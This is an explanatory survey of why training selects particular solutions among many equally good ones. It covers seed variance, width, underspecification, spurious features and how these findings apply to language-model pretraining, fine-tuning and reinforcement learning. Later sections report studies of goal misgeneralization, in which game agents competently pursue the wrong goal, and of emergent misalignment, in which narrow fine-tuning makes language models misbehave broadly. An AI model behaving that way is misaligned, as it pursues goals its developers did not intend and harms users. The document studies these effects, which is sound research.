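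Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, compare infinite and finite widths for networks whose weights are drawn at random, with a strong preference for weights that fit the data, instead of trained by gradient descent. The inputs are strings of *d* values, each +1 or −1, and the networks use the feature-learning scaling. Infinitely wide networks of this kind can learn a family of target functions from a number of examples polynomial in *d* exactly when networks of some polynomial width can. Both conditions hold exactly when a polynomial-size network can compute the targets with vanishing error.

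The proof samples a limited number of units from an infinitely wide solution and uses them to build a finite network that gives nearly the same output at every input. Infinite width therefore adds no special learning power. However, the theorem does not imply that two random draws agree. Vaintrob and Hänni note that the infinite-width limit is in general a mixture of solutions, so two draws could come from different ones.

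### Larger data sets and harder tasks

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) looked for the feature-learning limit in networks of practical size. They scaled the initial weights and learning rates so that features would keep changing at any width, and compared both the networks' losses and their outputs on individual test inputs.

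On CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million images resembling CIFAR-10, residual networks with only 128 channels per layer behaved almost like much wider ones throughout a full pass over the data. On ImageNet, the networks needed about 512 channels to do the same over four passes. A language model trained on one pass of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000. GPT-3, a much larger language model from 2020, is wider still, at 12,288.

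On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, all the networks matched early in training, then the narrow ones gradually fell behind. The wider a network was, the longer it kept up with the widest. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results are for increasing width at a fixed training time, so a width that is sufficient for a short run may be too small for a long one.

Variance across seeds was roughly proportional to 1/width, but an average of narrow networks over seeds still performed worse than a single wide network. Most of the performance gap remained after averaging, and the remaining gap was larger on harder tasks. In a simplified lazy model, the gap came from the kernel. Narrow networks had about the same range of learning speeds as wide ones, but more of the target function lay in directions they learned slowly.

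The results probably differ from those of Geiger and colleagues because of how long the networks trained. A network trained on 10,000 images until it fits every one has time to learn the slow directions. In the main experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the networks trained on each example once or a few times, so the networks that agreed did not fit their training data exactly.

In a separate 2023 experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 200,000 images, and the seed variance and the gap between widths on test images still approached zero as width increased. But when they trained on 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, seed variance was much larger, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wider ones. Label noise can therefore change the effect of extra width, as it can in double descent.

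In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) found that seed variance made up a larger share of the test error as the training set grew. They trained networks to compute polynomials, with 20 seeds on each of 20 training sets per setting. They subtracted each network's initial function, *f*₀, so none of the disagreement between seeds came directly from it.

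In this task, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls like 1/*P*² with *P* examples, while the variance of the kernel across seeds is proportional to 1/*h*, where *h* is the width. The two are equal when *P* is proportional to √*h*, so quadrupling the width only doubles the training-set size at which the seed begins to account for half the error. In the 2022 experiments, stronger feature learning increased this training-set size, and averaging over seeds reduced the error on larger training sets.

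The crossover grows as the square root of *h* only on tasks where error falls this fast. If error fell only like 1/*P*, the crossover would grow in proportion to *h*. This may be why seed variance was a small part of the error on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, where there was still a lot left to learn.

### Different weights, similar predictions

Training runs that begin almost identically can end far apart in weight space. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the same initial weights and data order, then made a tiny change to one network. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the pair reach different solutions. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

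The separation between the two networks was measured by the loss barrier, the largest rise in training loss along the straight line between their weights. Reordering the hidden units did not remove the barrier. A wider, shallower network was more stable, but some barrier remained even when the learning rate was increased over a longer period at the start of training. That network had about as many parameters as the standard one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

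Two networks can make the same predictions even if there is a barrier between them. In the two-weight network described earlier, which multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Kwok and colleagues did find signs that the networks computed different functions. The networks' internal features also differed, and averaging two networks' outputs worked better when those features were less alike. They did not measure seed variance.

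A fine-tuning experiment shows how closely predictions can agree even when weights differ. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapted a large pretrained model to predict people's brain activity as they watched films. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small adapters, each of which adds a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. They compared adapters from 15 seeds. In the table, an agreement of 1 means the adapters from two seeds changed the original model in the same direction, and 0 means their changes were unrelated.

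| Change to the pretrained model | Average agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted component | 0.151 |
| Features after one layer | 0.355 |
| Features after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Features after 32 layers, where the predictions are made | 0.860 |
| Predictions | 0.934 |

The near-zero agreement between weights comes from the adapters' design. One of each adapter's two thin matrices starts at random and changes little, so updates from different seeds are almost at right angles whatever they compute. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing adapters by their effects on real inputs. All 15 runs started from the same pretrained model, which may account for much of the agreement in those effects. The experiment did not vary width.

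### Agreement between seeds is not accuracy

The 15 adapted models agreed closely with one another, but their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.326 with the measured brain activity. Some of that shortfall comes from noise in the recordings, which no model could predict. The seed-specific part of each prediction was almost unrelated to the recordings, so removing it by averaging predictions across seeds helped very little.

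Averaging networks trained from different seeds cannot remove the error they share. If the errors of *n* networks each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With ρ = 0.9, averaging even infinitely many networks removes only 10% of the variance. The other 90% comes from shared error, which comparing seeds cannot reveal. For example, all networks that fit the training data exactly give the same wrong label to a mislabelled training image, so the variance across seeds there is zero.

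All these comparisons also use test inputs from much the same source as the training data. In the lazy formula, an input whose kernel values with all the training examples are near zero gets a prediction close to *f*₀(*x*), which varies from seed to seed. If we remove the initial function, every run predicts about zero for that input, whatever the correct answer is.

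## What the selected solution does on inputs unlike the training data

A test set from the same source as the training data can fail to reveal a mistake that every training run makes. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained and tested on photographs of grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. The change from grass to sand is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and those in training.

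In a linear model, we can calculate how much the error can grow when the input distribution shifts. Suppose the inputs vary independently along several directions, with variance *s* in one of them, and the learned weight in that direction is wrong by *e*. That direction then adds *se*² to the excess risk. If its variance changes to *s*′ and the true weights stay the same, it adds *s*′*e*² instead. So if no variance more than triples, the excess risk at most triples. But a direction whose variance rises from 0.0001 to 1 adds 10,000 times as much as before. A direction with no variance adds nothing to the test error, however wrong its weight is. Its weight is whatever the training procedure leaves there, as with the unseen direction in the earlier two-weight example.

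Suppose the cow detector has one feature for the animal and a stronger one for the background. A cow on grass is (1, 3) with label 1, and a photograph with neither is (−1, −3) with label −1. The intended weights (1, 0) fit both examples and have a squared norm of 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.1, 0.3), which also fits both but has a squared norm of 0.1. For a cow on sand, (1, −3), the intended weights give 1 and the learned weights give −0.8. More photographs of cows on grass would not change this result, and every run from zero produces the same error.

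### Models that tie on ordinary tests

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave very differently from one another when the data distribution shifts, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

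A simple epidemic model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. With β = 1.3 and *D* = 1, the rate is 0.3 per day, and about 3% of the population is infected at the peak. With β = 0.35 and *D* = 20, the early growth is the same but the peak is about 58%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the initial value of *D*.

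They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, varying the seed and the initialization of the fine-tuning. The stress tests used corrupted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in these 2020 experiments, with the standard deviation across copies.

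| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Accuracy varied more than ten times as much between copies on some corrupted pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. BiT, the larger network, was much more accurate after every shift, but its copies still differed in ways that did not show up on the ordinary test.

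Linear models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different random selection from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on new British patients. Their accuracy varied far more on non-British patients, and a model's rank on the British patients barely predicted its rank on the others (rank correlation 0.135).

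D'Amour and colleagues analysed how capacity affects underspecification in a network with fixed random first-layer weights, trained to the minimum-norm solution on noiseless labels. They divided the average squared difference between the predictions of two such networks by the test error of one. The ratio is small when the network has few units, rises quickly as units are added, and stays near 2 over a wide range of sizes. Since the squared difference between two runs averages twice the seed variance, a ratio of 2 means that seed variance makes up the whole error. Seed variance can still fall as networks widen, as found earlier, because the ratio reflects only its share of the error, and the error itself can shrink.

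The same analysis includes a distribution shift aimed at one network. Adding the same small vector, chosen using that network's random weights, to every input roughly tripled the network's error. A second network with different random weights and the same test error on unshifted inputs was almost unaffected. The shift resembles the adversarial changes discussed under benign overfitting, except that a single vector works for all inputs.

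Developers can test for more kinds of shift, but the guarantee covers only the kinds they sample from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat each requirement, such as avoiding rare road hazards, as a separate test with its own inputs and passing threshold. They prove how many new requirements are needed to estimate the gap between a model's average squared shortfall on its training requirements and its average across the whole population of requirements. To estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each. The estimate doesn't cover requirements that nobody thought to include in the population.

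### Why a larger model can rely more on the wrong feature

Underspecification leaves the choice of rule to chance. A spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, can instead lead training to the same wrong rule every time. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied two image tasks with such features. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

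In experiments from 2020, larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error, which is the error rate on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst. The experiments used a loss reweighted to help the small groups by making every group count equally. They also included a simulation in which the spurious feature was much less noisy than the intended one.

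| Data | Small model | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet10 at the smallest width | 25.6% | over 60% at large widths |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | best underparameterized model | 28.5% | about 55% |

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the norm required for each solution. Suppose there are 1,000 training images with labels +1 and −1. The background feature equals the label on 950 images and has the opposite sign on the other 50. The intended feature equals the label plus noise of standard deviation 1, so on its own it misclassifies 16% of images. Each image also has a very large number of irrelevant features, which together form a vector of squared length 10. These vectors are nearly orthogonal between images.

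As in benign overfitting, the model can use an image's irrelevant features to correct that image's score without affecting the other images' scores. Raising one score by *m* this way adds *m*²/10 to the squared norm of the weights. Since the logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin separator, we can compare rules by the smallest squared norm required for each to give every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

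With a weight of 1 on the background, 950 images score exactly 1 and the 50 exceptions score −1. Each exception's score has to rise by 2, which adds 0.4 to the squared norm, for a total of 1 + 50 × 0.4 = 21. If the model ignores the background and uses the intended feature, noise leaves roughly two thirds of all the images with scores below 1. Even with the best weight on that feature, correcting them brings the squared norm to about 47. The background solution has the smaller norm because it only has to memorize 50 exceptions, rather than correct hundreds of noisy images.

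The solution with the smallest norm uses both features, with a weight of about 0.8 on the background and 0.4 on the intended feature. Its squared norm is about 15. It gets about 80% of new exceptions wrong but almost none of the other images. Its average error is about 4%, compared with 16% for the intended feature alone, so it would score better on an ordinary test. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off in regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data like the training data.

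A small model has too few irrelevant features to memorize the exceptions, so reweighting works as intended. The exceptions together count as much as all the other images, and the background stops being useful. Once the model can fit every image, reweighting no longer changes the outcome, because the maximum-margin separator is the same for any positive weights. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a large enough linear model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds when there are at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each exception and the noise levels are suitable. In a comparable case without irrelevant features, the reweighted model's worst-group error is below one quarter.

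Discarding data works better than reweighting here. If we keep the 50 exceptions and only 50 of the other images, the background matches the label half the time and the smallest solution ignores it. A solution that uses the intended feature now has a size of about 5, whereas one that memorizes all 100 images outright would have a size of 10. The error is then about 16% in every group. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network. With balanced groups, increasing the network's capacity lowered both errors.

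The harmful effect of size appeared with reweighted training. Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) later tested training without reweighting more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using image and language models of several designs. Larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models (already trained on other data) often did better. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet18 with a pretrained ResNet152 cut worst-group error by about 18%.

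*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the classes were suitably balanced. Showing the smaller class more often made worst-group results worse in long training runs on two of the data sets, probably because the networks overfitted the few repeated examples. Cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one helped on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because it removed many of the already scarce pictures of landbirds on water.

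Pretraining may help by giving the model a less noisy version of the intended feature. In the worked example, reducing the standard deviation of that feature's noise from 1 to 0.2 lowers the penalty for relying on the feature from about 47 to about 2. The intended rule then has a far lower penalty than the background rule with its 50 memorized exceptions. Whether capacity helps or hurts thus depends on which rule has the lower penalty, given the data and the features.

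### An agent that learned to go right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This result was consistent across seeds.

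A 2023 replication, *CoinRun*, found that the coin had little effect on the trained agent's behavior. The agent collected it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that made random rightward moves and jumps. Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to test whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued past it.

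Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem. Those levels ruled out "always go right", but many other rules would have earned the same training reward, such as fetching the coin only in the altered levels and going right everywhere else. Training still mostly found the intended rule. The coin is easy to see, so following it may be simpler for a network than memorizing exceptions, as with the low-noise feature in the worked example. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation.

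The variety also does not have to cover every position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variety in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where it could appear, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

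*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that does not distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. The proof doesn't determine which goal the agent will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent was trained with a yellow line as the reward. When it was then offered a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

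Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, most of them with a second stage in which the target changed. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones. The choices were fairly consistent. In 89.7% of the pairs not used for fitting, a single score per object, fitted to some of the agent's other choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

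In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result. The agents kept their goals from the first training stage after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young reproduced these patterns with a small model in which each training stage moves a few hidden values just far enough to give the current target a fixed score. This is the same calculation as finding the exact fit nearest the starting weights in a linear model.

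Suppose shape has a strength of 2, colour has a strength of 1, and training raises the target's score to 5. Training on a red cross from zero is then the earlier problem with input (2, 1) and label 5, which ends at the weights (2, 1). The cross shape adds 2 × 2 = 4 to an object's score, and the colour red adds 1. If the second target is a red diamond, its score starts at 1 because it is red. Training raises that score to 5 by increasing the diamond shape's contribution from 0 to 3.2 and red's from 1 to 1.8, while the cross shape's contribution stays at 4. The agent would therefore still choose a black cross over a black diamond, even though the second stage rewarded it only for red diamonds.

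Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one seed per sequence of goals. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the choices almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. Their results still suggest that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs follows regular preferences, which depend on the agent's training history as well as its current goal.

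### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and experts surveyed before its discovery became public had not expected it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it occurs in three families of models and at many sizes, down to 0.5 billion parameters. Even an adapter that makes a rank-1 change to one weight matrix was enough to cause it.

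The training examples show bad behaviour on only one subject, so a narrow rule would fit them as well as a general one. In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training arrives at the general rule. They trained models to give bad advice only on the chosen subject, but had to penalise changes in behaviour on other subjects to do so. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a given norm, and random disturbances to the learned change damaged it less.

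Implicit regularization also favours lower loss and a smaller norm in simpler models. The broader solution may have both because a pretrained model already has a strong internal direction for general bad behaviour, so a small change along it fits the examples well, just as a small weight on the background was enough in the cow detector. The comparison is direct evidence that the solution with lower loss and a smaller norm can be the broader, more harmful one.

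The size of the effect is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad generalization as still contested.

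Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one narrow data set to see whether any would avoid the general solution. None produced a model that behaved better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. Training can therefore select the same rule consistently across schedules, even when it is the wrong rule. Unlike the schedule changes, the added penalty helped, because it made training favor the narrow rule.

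## How far the results carry over to large language models

The theory of models that fit their training data exactly suits some stages of large language model training much better than others. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers it generates.

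| Stage | What the model has to fit | Passes over the data | Exact fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of text | Usually about one | No |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | Every token of the example answers | Often several | Sometimes nearly |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, with no fixed labels | New answers at every step | Undefined, but many policies can earn the same reward |

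### Pretraining is far from an exact fit

To interpolate its pretraining text, a model would have to give every correct next token a probability of 1. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put a typical training loss at about 2 nats per token, equivalent to always giving the correct token a probability of about 14%. Much of this loss is unavoidable, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The margin theorems for gradient descent, Adam and Muon describe training after a network has classified every training example correctly, a point that pretraining never reaches.

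Model size is part of the reason. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They count a text as memorized to the extent that having the model lets us encode it in fewer bits. With ordinary text, part of this saving comes from general knowledge of the language, so they first used random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the training set grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

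Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The true capacity could be higher, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, in a different setting with much smaller transformers.

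In 2024, Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 28.8 billion bits. If each token carries 2 nats (2.9 bits) that a good model cannot predict, the text contains about 43 trillion bits, 1,500 times as many. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the ratio is about 6,900. Even if training could use all 16 bits of every parameter, the text would contain 340 times as many bits as the model could store. A model of this size would be near its interpolation threshold with only about 10 billion tokens. Llama 3 was therefore not overparameterized in pretraining, in the sense used throughout this account.

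Morris and colleagues also found double descent when they trained models on datasets of different sizes. Test loss rose as the amount of information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorize each text separately has to share information between texts, and so learns general patterns.

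The second descent began when the dataset grew too large for the fixed-size model to fit, so it isn't evidence for very large models. The earlier linear model with 200 features behaved the same way once the number of examples passed 200. Ordinary pretraining is on this side of the peak, where classical theory already expects good generalization.

### Bounds that tighten with scale

With fewer parameters than tokens, even a bound based on counting bits can be informative. Finzi and colleagues proved one for a compressed copy of a language model. With high probability,

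test loss ≤ training loss + *C* ln *V* + Σ√*C* + √(2*C*) + *q*.

Here *V* is the vocabulary size, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and *q* is the loss added by compression. The complexity *C* is roughly the number of parameters per training token, times the bits kept for each parameter, times ln 2.

In the example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the copy keeps 3 bits per parameter, and there are 20 training tokens per parameter, about the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The four terms added to the training loss are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1 nats. With a training loss of 2 nats, the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing at random. The classical bound for the small image network in the random-label experiments gave no guarantee.

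Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. The second and fourth terms shrank as the models grew, but the two largest terms stayed the same because *C* did. To argue that *C* should fall too, they used the loss curve to estimate how much information each model had absorbed from its text. The estimate grew only as the square root of the number of parameters. It is looser than simple counting for the Pythia models, but on the fitted trend it would become tighter somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

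The argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given, so it doesn't explain why the models absorb so little information. The bound also covers only next-token prediction in contexts from the training text. A model writing a long answer soon has to continue from its own output, and the bound doesn't cover the quality of what it writes there.

In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) proved that the gap between training and test error is small for any model, however large, if there are enough training examples relative to the Rényi entropy of the data, a measure of how evenly the data spread over the possible examples. The theorem applies to any training method that does not depend on the order of the examples. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the entropy. If there are a thousand possible examples, all equally likely, the bound requires on the order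 of a thousand training examples, so most test examples will already have appeared in training. Long passages of text are so varied that no dataset has close to the number of examples needed.

### Growing a model on a fixed amount of text

Pretraining could move closer to an exact fit if developers run short of new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) imitated such a shortage by using only 200 million tokens of web text. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each for several passes over the text. The largest had 140 times as many parameters per token as is usually recommended. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store about as much information as the text contains, and the largest about nine times as much.

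With the usual settings, both extra passes over the training data and extra parameters eventually raised the loss on held-out text. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each size. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The largest model also had fewer layers than the second largest, which may have contributed.

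Stronger weight decay restored steady improvement. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much as a ridge penalty does. The customary value is 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned together at every size, the loss followed

loss ≈ 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model roughly halves the remaining distance to 3.43. Without the stronger weight decay, the best loss was about 3.75. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay only for the smallest model and reused that value for the others, the loss no longer fell steadily.

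The result agrees with the theory of linear regression, in which the best ridge penalty removes the double-descent peak. In these runs, implicit regularization from the optimizer and architecture was not enough to make a larger model better, and the explicit penalty had to grow with the model.

*Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (Fraij and Dauncey, 2025) used a much smaller dataset, about 302,000 training tokens of Shakespeare. Fraij and Dauncey compared ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token, with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage. They varied the width of 12-layer transformers and trained each for up to 50 passes over the data.

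| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes before a peak appears | 21 | 33 |
| Width at the peak | about 400 | about 600 |
| Lowest test loss, bits per token | 6.58 | 7.08 |
| Width and passes at the lowest loss | 432 and 18 | 1,176 and 31 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss. Test loss stayed high at every width beyond the peak, so neither kind of model had a pronounced second descent. With early stopping, neither had a peak. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the second descent seen in image classification may not apply to language modelling. One tiny dataset is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since they used a weight decay of 0.1, which was far too weak for the large models in the experiment with 200 million tokens. Still, these results don't suggest that making a language model bigger will by itself undo the harm from memorizing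 its training text.

### Equal loss does not mean equal predictions

Kim and colleagues also trained five models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The models' losses were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.0082. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order of the data did.

A single regularized model had a loss of 3.57. Averaging the logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities) of several regularized models of the same size lowered the loss steadily, toward an estimated 3.34 for infinitely many. Averaging three models brought the loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging reduced the loss by up to 28 times the standard deviation between seeds.

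Suppose there are only two possible tokens. At one position, model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and model B gives it 0.2. At the next position, the probabilities are swapped. Both models have an average loss of 0.92 nats. Averaging their logits gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at both positions, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

Kim and colleagues' estimates suggest that training runs continue to disagree as models grow, so averaging the models still helps a lot at any size. They estimated a loss of 3.17 for averages of infinitely many models of unlimited size, against 3.43 for one such model. Both numbers are extrapolations from four sizes, and the averaged models generally had weaker weight decay and more passes over the data, which favors averaging. This is still the most direct evidence from language models against the idea that capacity alone makes training runs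 converge on one function. In 2023, Vyas and colleagues had found that a single wide network did better than an average of networks, but mostly in runs far from an exact fit.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues generated text with eight averaged models and trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original. The single model reached a loss of 3.36. A model of that size could therefore express a much better function than ordinary training on the same 200 million tokens had found, without the extra parameters of the eight models.

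### Fine-tuning can memorize its examples

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a model to fit almost exactly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on long worked solutions to problems. They compared many passes over a few examples with one pass over many, using 51,200 training steps in each case. The table gives the share of training tokens that were the model's top prediction, and the model's average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

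| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B, training tokens | Olmo3-7B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, training tokens | Qwen3-4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

The larger model memorized 400 solutions completely and still did more than twice as well as it did after a single pass over 51,200. Its accuracy stopped rising at about the point where it had memorized all 400. The smaller model peaked earlier and then got much worse, so memorization was not harmless for every model.

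Meanwhile the loss on held-out solutions kept rising. Growing confidence may partly explain this, as with the image classifier trained by Soudry and colleagues, but Kopiczko and colleagues call the benefit of repetition an open problem. Part of the benefit is simply that the model finished more of its answers. After one pass, the larger model finished only 24% within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning how to set out a long argument more than particular facts.

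A dataset this small leaves most of the model's behaviour undetermined, so the training settings matter. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that fine-tuning runs with similar gains on a new task could differ greatly in how much earlier ability they kept. Low learning rates caused little forgetting, but high ones could cause a lot. The examples also did not determine how the narrowly fine-tuned models would behave on unrelated subjects, and training led them to misbehave there.

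### Reinforcement learning has many equally good policies

Reinforcement learning also involves a choice among equally good solutions, although it has no labels to interpolate. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses its answers, and very different policies can earn the same reward.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning favours the policies closest to the one it started from. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In their simplest experiment, a network receives an image of a handwritten digit and earns a reward for outputting any digit of the same parity (even or odd).

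Suppose the original network, given a 4, answers "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 20%, and odd digits with the remaining 20%. Every policy that avoids odd digits earns the full reward. The closest one keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, with 75% on "4" and 25% on "8", and its divergence from the original is 0.22 nats. A policy that always answers "8" also earns the full reward, but its divergence is 1.61 nats. Supervised training on the label "8" leads to that policy. Reinforcement learning samples answers that the network already gives and makes the rewarded ones more likely, so it tends to stay close to the original. This resembles how training a linear model leads to the exact fit nearest its starting weights, except that the distance is between answer probabilities instead of weights.

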